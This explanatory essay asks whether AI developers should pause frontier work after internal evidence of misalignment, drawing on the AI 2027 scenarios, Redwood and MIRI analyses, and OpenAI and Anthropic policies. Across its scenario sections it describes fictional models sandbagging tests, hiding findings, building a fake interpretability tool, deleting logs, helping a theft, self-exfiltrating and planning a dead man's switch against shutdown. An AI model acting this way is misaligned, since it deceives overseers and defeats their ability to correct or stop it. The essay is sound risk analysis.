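# The choice to pause frontier AI development after internal evidence of misalignment

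## The decision and how takeover scenarios stage it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Companies test these models for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals or follows principles other than those its developer intended. A pause after internal evidence of misalignment is a developer's decision to halt some or all of its work with a frontier model because its own staff have found signs of misalignment, often before anyone outside the company knows.

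People who study the risk disagree about whether the company should stop once the evidence appears, continue with closer monitoring and more safety training, or pause only if rivals do the same. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, paused parts of their work over a mix of security incidents, hacking ability and worries about alignment. But the fullest accounts of how the choice might go are still fictional scenarios. Forecasters write these dated, step-by-step stories of AI systems taking control away from people partly to find the points where events could go either way.

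The central example is *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped it and started again many times. *AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month until its best model is doing most of its research. In October 2027, a committee has to decide whether to keep using that model, and the story has a separate ending for each answer.

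### How OpenBrain comes to depend on Agent-4

OpenBrain first trains a neural network to predict text from the internet, then trains it to follow instructions and respect the Spec, a written document of goals and rules. It also trains the model extensively with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. The tasks include video games, coding problems and, increasingly, real research.

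Research matters most to OpenBrain because the company is betting on automated AI research, in which AI systems design, code and test their successors. AI 2027 measures this with a multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone. The multiplier is 1.5 with Agent-1 and 3 with Agent-2. It starts at about 4 with Agent-3 and reaches about 50 with Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of past progress, with larger computers accounting for the other half. It therefore treats a multiplier of 4 as roughly doubling the overall speed of progress.

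By then OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person, and together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Outsiders can see very little of this. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its best models for internal deployment, which means a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. The British government has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined deployment as release to outsiders, so the government learns nothing. About ten people work on alignment inside the secret part of the project.

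Agent-4 turns out misaligned for a rather mundane reason, which is that honesty was not what earned the highest scores. Most of its training rewards success at hard tasks. A small part aims at honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions the training process cannot tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. So Agent-4 comes out with drives to succeed at tasks and to push AI capabilities forward, and it handles everything else as a constraint, much as a profit-minded chief executive handles regulation. (The authors admit that the comparison is anthropomorphic.)

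AI 2027 also distinguishes between degrees of misalignment in its models. Agent-3 is misaligned in that it flatters people and covers up its failures, but it does not scheme against anyone. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, meaning that it recognises that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and acts to protect its own. OpenBrain has given it the job of designing the next model, and it plans to make that model loyal to Agent-4. It does not try to break out of the datacenter.

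### The anomalies, the memo and the request

OpenBrain's testers, by now mostly copies of Agent-3, add random noise to some copies of Agent-4. The noisy copies do better on certain alignment tasks, although noise would normally make a model worse. The natural explanation is that Agent-4 had been deliberately underperforming on those tasks, which researchers call sandbagging, and that the noise disrupted the sandbagging more than the underlying skill. Most other tasks show no such improvement, which makes the result harder to dismiss. Agent-4 had anticipated the test and sandbagged on some unrelated tasks to spoil the comparison, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the testers would use.

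Interpretability probes, which read a model's internal activity and classify what it is processing, also raise flags. They indicate that copies of Agent-4 are processing ideas about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Some of this could be innocent, since alignment research requires a model to think about deception. The probes also give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that all of these alarms are false.

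The alignment team also has evidence from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. From these the team concludes that a scheming model would keep its goals through OpenBrain's training and that the company's tests would not detect it. This evidence does not show whether Agent-4 is scheming.

The worried researchers can argue that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably catch a scheming model, that some tests hint at scheming anyway, and that the probes keep triggering. Their colleagues answer that such tests and probes often mislead, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 monitoring it. These safeguards are weaker than they sound, because Agent-3 is much less capable than Agent-4 and OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity.

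Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that even this much detection may be optimistic, and they think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 at all.

The researchers set out their case in an internal memo, and in tense meetings the safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4 until the team can complete further tests. OpenBrain would go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor, even if that successor were less capable. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is two months behind. At fifty times the normal pace, two months produce about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, which helps explain why such a short lead matters so much to everyone in the story.

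### What the committee hears

A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the government intervenes after the uproar. The White House was already worried about misalignment, jobs, and the concentration of power in one private company. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, a joint management body of government employees and company leaders. It also considers replacing the CEO, but backs off when employees protest. The people who will judge Agent-4 therefore include the executives who built the company around it.

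The concerned researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are going by in weeks, that the entire project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is close behind. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they regard both as extreme and unlikely.

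The proposed treaty gets little consideration, even though the other side wants one. China had sounded out American diplomats about arms control in August, without result.

The CEO feigns neutrality and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while OpenBrain proceeds at almost full speed. The offer appeals to a divided committee because it lets members respond to the evidence without slowing development much. Whether it would work depends on whether the extra training changes the model's goals or only how it behaves when tested, and the committee has no way to tell which has happened.

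### Two votes of six to four

In AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two of the ten members decide the outcome by changing their votes. The evidence and arguments are identical in both branches. AI 2027 gives public pressure and the members' own fears as the reasons for the vote to slow down.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain amends the Spec, retrains the model briefly with a new technique, and the warning signs go away. AI 2027 says, "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work." Agent-4 behaves more carefully from then on, and OpenBrain no longer has the evidence that might have prompted a second vote. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. The monitoring system stays in place, but Agent-5 designed much of it and also manages what the committee sees. Agent-5 also builds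 a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign.

In November the committee effectively gets another chance to pause. DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. "Why stop when we are winning?" OpenBrain's leaders ask the President. A month earlier, the reason to continue was that the lead was too small to risk, and now the reason is that the lead is too good to waste. If a lead of any size can justify continuing, its size is not really deciding the matter. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030.

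After the vote to slow down, Agent-4 keeps running because a strong faction still wants speed. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of the model had used to communicate. The copies now have to write to each other in English, in ordinary chat channels, where weaker models can read every message. Many copies must invent new lies to keep up earlier ones, and the alignment team collects the lies to train a lie detector.

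OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise about fivefold. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks and ask each the same questions about its past research. The versions all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to follow. But the questioners are specialists in the subject, and when they press for details, the versions contradict one another. The questioning reveals that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the internals of models like itself, and had hidden this so it could use it on its successor.

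In this ending, the vote leads to an investigation, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after the investigation finds evidence against it. According to a footnote, this evidence is enough for OpenBrain's leaders and would be far more than enough for most people.

The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in readable English. Agent-4 had reasoned in a dense internal code ("neuralese") that nobody could follow. Giving that up slows research, because Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by that point. Safer-1 is still misaligned, since OpenBrain trained it in much the same way, but people can read its reasoning and so can catch it plotting. OpenBrain also enlists Agent-4, the model being replaced, to help train Safer-1, because research now moves too fast for humans to keep up alone.

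By December OpenBrain has lost its lead, and its models and DeepCent's have similar ability. OpenBrain regains the lead through extra hardware. The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 percent to 50 percent. DeepCent has about 10 percent. In January 2028 Safer-2 roughly matches Agent-4's ability in October, so the detour has set OpenBrain back about three months, but the new model is aligned. By February Safer-3 speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's model.

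DeepCent faces a similar decision in January. Its staff have heard about Agent-4 and suspect that their model has the same fault, but they see no way to slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have alignment methods that reduce performance only slightly, and the Chinese leadership orders DeepCent to adopt one that looks good to everyone present. This is close to the compromise OpenBrain's CEO had proposed, except that DeepCent is behind rather than ahead.

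### Luck in the slowdown ending

Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that the hopeful branch is not a recommendation. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. Then they returned to the same branching point and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. They endorse slowing down over racing, but do not endorse many of the other decisions in either branch. The group has since proposed something much broader than one company shelving one model. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.

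Max Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Writing for himself in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending the only realistic path of the two and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. He doubts that political leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the slowdown ending. Because they are used to managing people, he expects them to conclude that the AI needs better oversight, when in his view it needs a different kind of mind. He also expects that if one country stopped and rolled back its models, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, he thinks, people who favour speed would take the models to other countries and start again there.

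The list of what has to go right partly supports him. The tests have to catch Agent-4, and the committee has to vote to slow down. Agent-4 has to tolerate the memory lock, and its isolated copies have to contradict each other under questioning. The rival companies have to give up their computing power without a court fight, and a training method that produces an aligned model has to be found within about three months. If, purely for illustration, each of these six steps had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all six would succeed about 12 percent of the time. The steps are surely not independent, since a government serious enough to slow down is also more likely to win over the rival companies, so the true figure could be much higher. It could also be lower, because 70 percent looks generous for some of the steps.

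The authors answer part of this criticism by explaining that they wrote the branch to find the most likely way through from a bad starting point. Any such path will contain some luck, as Harms grants, and he calls the ending an exercise in hope. But this justifies the ending only as a thought experiment, not as evidence that a pause would probably succeed. The authors' narrower claim, that slowing down is the better of the two choices, can survive Harms's criticism because it requires only that stopping improve the odds.

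### An Agent-4 that resists

The other criticism is that Agent-4 resists too little. It is superhuman at hacking, it guards the network, and its copies could presumably read about the memo like everyone else. Yet it lets the humans lock its memory and later switch it off.

*AI 2027* treats an escape by Agent-4 as possible but not the most likely course, since someone would eventually notice and the model had more to gain by looking trustworthy. It also lists reasons for the model to run. Making a successor loyal might be hard, the punishment for a failed attempt might only be hasty and ineffective retraining, and copies outside the datacenter could act more freely. In his MIRI essay, Harms points out that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, so it would know that an oversight committee might shut it down. He expects a model like that to take control of its own servers and set up a dead man's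 switch, which triggers automatically if the company turns the model off. After a shutdown, he would expect it to campaign for legal personhood and find a government willing to host it.

A defender of the original plot could say that Agent-4 may be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at company politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 learns of the decision. Secrecy would be difficult, though, because someone has to plan, code and test the lock, and do so on a network that Agent-4 is guarding. The criticism that Agent-4 would expect a shutdown seems more damaging than the argument from luck, which lowers the chance that a pause succeeds. An Agent-4 that expects a shutdown could make the weeks of deliberation themselves dangerous.

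The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) takes the objection into account and makes two main changes to the plot. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 does not "go down without a fight." Alignment is also slightly easier in this version, and the American government is somewhat more competent. The dates stay the same, although 2027 was never the team's median forecast for superhuman AI, and its author expects much the same dynamics if the events happened in 2030 or 2035.

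This story contains more than one occasion to stop development. In the spring of 2027, a NeuroMorph model, Neuro-2, updates the software that dispenses medicine in a hospital network. It removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the code faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the logs that the model had registered the danger of an overdose and gone ahead without telling the engineers. The company immediately takes Neuro-2 off the market and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4 percent to 9, but it does not stop development. A few months later, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead, it starts using the next model internally, even though it cannot rule out that the misalignment has only become subtler.

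Evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned then builds up through September, and the researchers circulate their memo, as before. This time, Agent-4 has prepared for discovery. Chinese hackers often try to steal OpenBrain's models, and Agent-4, which helps run the company's security, lets the next attempt succeed and hides the traces. By the time the memo leaks on October 10, a full copy of Agent-4 is in China and has allied itself with DeepCent's misaligned model.

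OpenBrain locks the shared memory, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other while the Department of Energy supervises. A week of testing gives ambiguous results, in part because Agent-4 has deleted incriminating entries from its logs. But the government's experts conclude that an adversarially misaligned model could probably protect its goals against any further training. This rules out the compromise from *AI 2027*, because the only remedy left is to shut such a model down and train a new one by other methods. The White House decides that it cannot run an AI that is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy of Agent-4.

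OpenBrain complies, but the order achieves much less than it should. Elaris is allowed to keep running Elara-3 under strict controls, so in principle the country still has a strong model to build on, though Elaris had fallen further behind OpenBrain over the summer. But the theft has already put China ahead. DeepCent starts freezing its own copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but before it finishes, the model smuggles itself out to commercial computers around the world. In November it releases its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to run, and more than a dozen governments adopt it. The story ends with a treaty and a bargain among the AIs that reserves three quarters of space for the misaligned ones. People survive, which makes this a better result than the race ending, but the decision to stop, though correct and carried out by the company, came about three weeks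 too late.

### When nobody decides

In the alternative timeline that Harms sketches in his MIRI essay, the evidence of misalignment never forces anyone to make a choice. He expects the warning signs to be cruder than in *AI 2027*. By August 2027, models at the level of Agent-3 try to escape their datacenters, lie to their operators and fall into traps set by researchers, but hardly anyone except alignment researchers cares. At other times the same models are extremely cooperative. Managers compare them to difficult employees and try better management techniques, and people in power learn to ignore the warnings. The White House does start to pull the companies together, but it does so because of reports that China is ahead, not because of anything a safety team has found.

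Harms offers this as his best guess and does not argue for it at length, so it should carry no more weight than a guess. But it reveals an assumption that the other scenarios share. Each has a memo, a leak and a body with the authority to act, which together turn scattered odd results into a question that somebody has to answer by a certain date.

| Scenario | Trigger | Who decides | Stated reason | Outcome |
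|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Noise tests, probes, leaked memo | Oversight Committee, 6–4 to continue | Evidence inconclusive, rival two months behind | Quick fixes hide the problem; the AIs take over |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | The same | Oversight Committee, 6–4 to slow down | Public pressure and fear of misalignment | Shutdown after more evidence; OpenBrain loses its lead and rebuilds it |
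| Kokotajlo and colleagues, DeepCent in the slowdown ending | Suspicion after OpenBrain's experience | Chinese leadership | Any slowdown means falling further behind | DeepCent adopts a cheap alignment method and carries on |
| AI Futures Project, Neuro-2 | Four hospital deaths, then the model's logs | NeuroMorph | Danger to patients, public anger | Neuro-2 leaves the market; development continues |
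| AI Futures Project, Agent-4 | Memo, leak, a week of mutual testing | US President | Model more likely than not misaligned | Shutdown at OpenBrain, after the model has already got out |
| MIRI (Harms's timeline) | Escape attempts, lies, ambiguous alarms | Nobody | None | No pause; the race continues and people lose control |

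## The case for stopping when the evidence appears

OpenBrain's safety team wanted the company to suspend the suspect model until somebody understood it. On this view, a developer who finds real signs of misalignment in a model should immediately stop using and training it. If no rival will do the same, the developer should still pause unilaterally, without a commitment from the others.

People who argue this way usually grant that the evidence will be inconclusive. Their claim is that waiting for conclusive evidence is the mistake. The argument has four premises:

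1. A misaligned model that helps build its successor can pass its goals on to it.
2. Evidence of misalignment becomes harder to obtain as models get better at hiding it.
3. A false alarm costs weeks of work, while a missed alarm may be irreversible.
4. A lead over rivals makes people safer only if the developer spends some of it on safety.

The premise about leads answers the obvious reply, which is that stopping throws away a hard-won advantage. (A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leading developer's present capability.)

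### Who holds the view

The main proponents of stopping exactly when internal evidence of misalignment appears are the fictional safety team in AI 2027. Real people who sympathise with this view tend to want to stop either earlier or later.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks developers should stop building more capable AI now, without waiting for a particular model to show warning signs. He also thinks a company helps by stopping even if no others follow. The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* calls for any one company to close and announce that it does not know how to make its technology safe. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* more modestly proposes that Anthropic put all its resources into safety for three months and let outsiders verify this.

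Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, labels his plans for misalignment risk from A to D, roughly by how much people are willing to sacrifice for safety. Plan C is for a responsible company that leads by one to twelve months and will accept costly delays, but lacks the stronger government help that would make Plan A or B possible. In Plan D, the leading company may keep training more capable systems regardless of what its safety team thinks. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* condenses a long roadmap for Plan C by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027. They want the company to pause, alone if necessary, but by default it would do so at a certain level of capability, whether or not anyone has found misalignment.

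Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the power to stop a frontier model and has come fairly close to this view. When OpenAI paused some RL training in August 2026, he said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. He also said OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But neither man named a precise trigger or committed to stopping all work on a suspect model. OpenAI's motives for the pause were also mixed. Altman spoke of "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in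 AI safety standoff*, but OpenAI's own announcement led with a security breach and a new model's hacking ability.

### Passing goals to a successor

A model can shape its successor without escaping or attacking anyone. Greenblatt and Larsen rank shaping a successor as the worst thing a company has to prevent before it can trust its models, ahead of sabotaging safety research, gaining political influence inside the company, and escaping.

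One argument for stopping starts from the prediction that far more capable AIs will one day run the largest datacenters, and that their goals will depend on how the previous generation of AIs trained and tested them. A model trying to preserve its own goals would therefore do best to stay where it is and influence the next model. A company makes this easier when it lets its models design training algorithms and generate training data.

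But the model would also need a method for giving a successor particular goals, a problem its human developers have not solved. It might need to do this research in secret, perhaps by running unmonitored copies of itself on the company's machines. The goals might also not last. Greenblatt and Larsen note that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, seems to remove many hidden loyalties. They are describing loyalties planted by outside attackers, though, and a misaligned model involved in every round of training could put its goals back each time.

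This premise is a strong reason to take a suspect model off all work on its successor, but it is not by itself a reason to stop training the model or to stop customers using it to write letters.

### Evidence that gets harder to obtain

The case against further training is that it may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Anthropic has described a procedure in which staff run alignment audits to look for hidden goals, deception or sabotage. If the audits turn up warning signs, staff look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. Advocates of stopping would answer that each retry is another chance to produce a model that passes the audit without being any better aligned.

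OpenAI watches for misalignment mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to disguise it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because reasoning is now mixed with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

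Of these changes, only the manipulation counts as hiding in the sense the premise needs, though the others also leave less to read. Detection may improve too. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals, and more capable models could help researchers build them. The premise assumes that hiding will improve faster than detection, which is an empirical question.

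If the premise is true, it also creates a problem for those who rely on it, because a policy of stopping when evidence appears will catch models that hide misalignment poorly and miss those that hide it well. This supports Soares's position, which is to stop without waiting for such evidence, and it also supports a trigger based on capability. Developers would still have just as much reason to act on any evidence that did appear.

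### False alarms and missed alarms

The asymmetry between the two errors is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster if the company continues, and e the chance that a pause would then prevent the disaster. Let L be the loss from the disaster and C the cost of the pause. Stopping is worth it when

p × e × L > C.

If the disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as the pause, and a pause has a 50% chance of preventing it, then a 1 in 5,000 chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify stopping. These figures are invented, but they show why advocates of stopping are not persuaded by the objection that the evidence is inconclusive.

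This is too easy, because it counts only weeks of work as the cost of a pause. A pause may also let a less careful rival take the lead and cause the same disaster. If q is the extra chance of that, the condition becomes

p × e > q + C/L.

Because C/L is tiny, the decision depends almost entirely on whether p × e is larger than q. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous (p) and a 50 percent chance that a pause would help (e), p × e is 5 percent. Stopping is then the better choice if the danger a pause adds from rivals (q) is 1 percent, but not if it is 8 percent. The asymmetry between C and L is decisive only when q is small, which depends on facts about the rivals.

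For small stops, q is close to zero and the asymmetry is convincing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for such stops. When the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. But a mistaken stop under this rule interrupts one activity, whereas the company could lose the lead if it shelved its best model.

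### Spending a lead

A company that is three months ahead and never slows down may build the dangerous system three months sooner. Its lead could still help if it is more careful than its rivals at full speed, but most of the lead's value comes from being able to slow down without falling behind.

Greenblatt and Larsen plan how to divide up that time. Under Plan C, the company keeps raising capability even after scheming becomes a serious worry, relying on safeguards to contain it. It pauses once its AIs are capable enough that, if aligned, they could take over both AI research and safety research. The company then uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy before letting them manage further development. It saves the rest because the AIs will need time too.

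Pausing this late lets researchers study more powerful systems and use more capable AIs, which get more safety research done per week. This makes sense only if the risk before that point is fairly low. The roadmap doesn't state that assumption, so the distillation has to add it.

Plan C conflicts with stopping at the first good evidence. If the lead is three months, a one-month pause for a false alarm leaves only two months for the later pause that Greenblatt and Larsen care about most. They would accept some risk of losing control earlier to protect that time. They allow for pausing sooner if the safeguards will not hold until the threshold, or if the lead is unusually large. They would also slow down early if security is so poor that Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing models and algorithms, since slowing the leader would then slow them too.

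Evidence of scheming does not automatically meet any of these conditions, because the safeguards are supposed to work even if the model is scheming. The safeguards around Agent-4 were plainly too weak to do so.

Plan C also assumes a company that behaves much more reasonably than Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* makes a similar assumption with an imaginary developer, Magma, whose sole objective is to minimise such risks. Even if a company follows Plan C, Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

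A pause of a few months may be too short. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, built around a list that Soares wrote in 2017, warns that attempts to align systems as opaque as today's will very likely fail. A developer probably needs to have spent the preceding years steering towards systems that are easier to align. If so, spending a lead on a pause is necessary but far from sufficient, because the company needed to begin that work years before the evidence of misalignment appeared.

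### When the alarms keep coming

A company that halts its best model three times and finds nothing will be less willing to halt it a fourth time, when the problem may be real. A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* goes further, calling a lone pause a "one-time-only irreversible move" with very little chance of leading to a global one. On that view, the company should save its pause for when it matters most.

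The simple calculation above does not show this problem because it treats each alarm separately. A company with a twelve-week lead that stops for three weeks at every alarm uses up its lead after four alarms.

One way to make repeated stops practical is to keep most of them small. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted model runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and within weeks it also paused some RL training, so a company can evidently stop parts of its work more than once. But these halts were partial, and OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays", so the halts are weak evidence that a company could repeatedly give up its best model.

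*A frontier AI company should shut down* asks anyone who would stop later, but not now, to say under what conditions they would stop, how people will know that those conditions hold, and why anyone should expect the company to follow through. If evidence gets scarcer as models improve, a company that waits for stronger evidence may never get it. This seems a good argument against putting off the decision indefinitely, but a weaker one against a company that ignores its weakest warning signs and says beforehand which ones it will act on.

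### The danger elsewhere

Stopping one company's model has no direct effect on other developers' models. *Ten people on the inside* predicts that if many companies deploy powerful AI at once, at least some will be careless about misalignment. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a lone halt is not credible without assurances and would probably have little effect on the wider race.

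If the suspect model belongs to the leading company, it is also the most capable model in existence, so stopping its development removes the nearest danger. The company can then use the time before rivals reach the same point, which is roughly the length of its lead. *A frontier AI company should shut down* suggests that instead of closing, a company could spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money runs out.

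Greenblatt and Larsen consider a similar option, which they call self-immolation. The leading company stops scaling, lets others overtake it, and offers its safety methods to whoever takes the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen suspect that rivals would fail to apply those methods properly, but warn that a company has selfish reasons to believe this. They also think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to stop, though it might be obvious in hindsight that stopping was right.

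Advocates also expect a halt to change what others do. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* predicts heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have both said they would stop if others did. It cites as precedent Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, after which the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a national AI safety institute. That is a much smaller response than a rival halting its training. A commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* thinks the public would take such a signal seriously only from OpenAI or Anthropic, and would see any other company as a loss-making firm looking for an excuse.

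Another reply from the discussion of an Anthropic pause is that it hardly matters who leads. If a smart enough AI can solve alignment, any new leader will use one, since no company wants to lose control of its own models. If alignment is extremely hard, every company will fail at it. This leaves out the case in which alignment is possible but takes so much time and effort that only a careful leader would do the work. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote Plan C with roughly that case in mind. The company that gives up its lead may then be the only one willing to do the work.

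## The case for continuing under added safeguards

Many people who want a company to continue fear that a careful developer would hand its lead to a careless one by pausing. They conclude that the company should keep developing while it retrains the suspect model, monitors it more closely and takes it off the most dangerous work. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's CEO offers roughly this compromise. A more serious version would commit the company to explaining what each safeguard is meant to prevent, testing whether it works, and stopping development if it doesn't.

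It is easy to add safeguards to the earlier calculation, in which p was the chance that the model is dangerous, e the chance that a pause would prevent the disaster, and q the extra danger from rivals. Let s be the share of disasters from a dangerous model that the safeguards would prevent. Leaving out the small cost of the pause itself, stopping is now worth it when

p × (1 − s) × e > q.

In the earlier example, p × e was 5 percent. If q is 2 percent, a company without safeguards should stop. If safeguards would prevent four disasters in five, the left side falls to 1 percent and the company should continue.

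Much therefore depends on s, which is easy to overestimate. A monitor might catch ordinary bad behaviour 99 times in 100 and still do badly against a model that has information about the monitor. The formula should use only the monitor's performance against the dangerous model.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, even if that meant pausing. Its reasons for withdrawing the promise overlap heavily with the case for continuing.

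One reason was that the evidence had turned out to be much less clear than the company expected. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model may or may not have crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. More powerful models are out by the time laboratory trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act because it was uncertain about the risk itself.

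It also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and the need for safeguards that no single company could provide. For instance, the research institute RAND judged that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These reasons mostly concern people misusing a model, so they apply only partly to a model with the wrong goals. The point about ambiguity still applies. In a 2026 test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had real internet access because someone had misconfigured the test. It recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation," according to Anthropic's account, which members of Congress quote in a letter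 from Rep. Casar's office. A defender could call this confusion. The letter describes it as a model reasoning its way past a correct conclusion, which is more worrying. The two readings call for different fixes, and one incident isn't enough to tell which is right.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and others did not, the least careful firms would set the pace for everyone, and the careful ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

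Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. In August 2026 the situation was closer to the reverse. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, while Anthropic, which one analyst described as essentially in the lead, was not slowing down broadly. If a leading developer continues so that others won't set the pace, it sets the pace itself. It may do so more safely than its rivals would, but the argument for continuing then depends on its safeguards rather than on how fast its rivals are moving.

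The argument about safety research has a similar limit. Some forms of misalignment may appear only in strong models, and weaker ones may lack the skill to hide anything, so researchers need to study strong models. But a company that stops training a model and takes it off internal work still has the model and can run copies of it in isolation. It does gradually lose access to the most capable models and the revenue that pays for the research. This is a good reason to avoid a pause of several years, but a much weaker reason to avoid a pause of a few weeks.

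The old promise also had a problem that would affect any strict rule about stopping. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Misalignment findings could create a similar incentive, because if every alarming result stops the company's best model, managers have a reason to call the result inconclusive. A company that can respond with tighter restrictions may be more willing to admit what it has found.

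### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's fullest defence of continuing is a 186-page risk report, published on August 14, that covers its models up to July 15. Axios reported the company's position that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. But two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training and testing after its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic cited those incidents in the risk report when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

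The report also revealed Model 2, a somewhat stronger model that Anthropic has no plans to release but uses heavily for coding and generating data. Before deploying it widely inside the company, Anthropic held a short review and then tried it in places with better controls. This is an example of continuing under safeguards with a model that outsiders can't examine.

The argument about misalignment has a definite structure, which the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lays out claim by claim. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying itself to outside computers. It then divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that would show up across many situations, and an unknown kind that would show up only in particular ones. For each kind,

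risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

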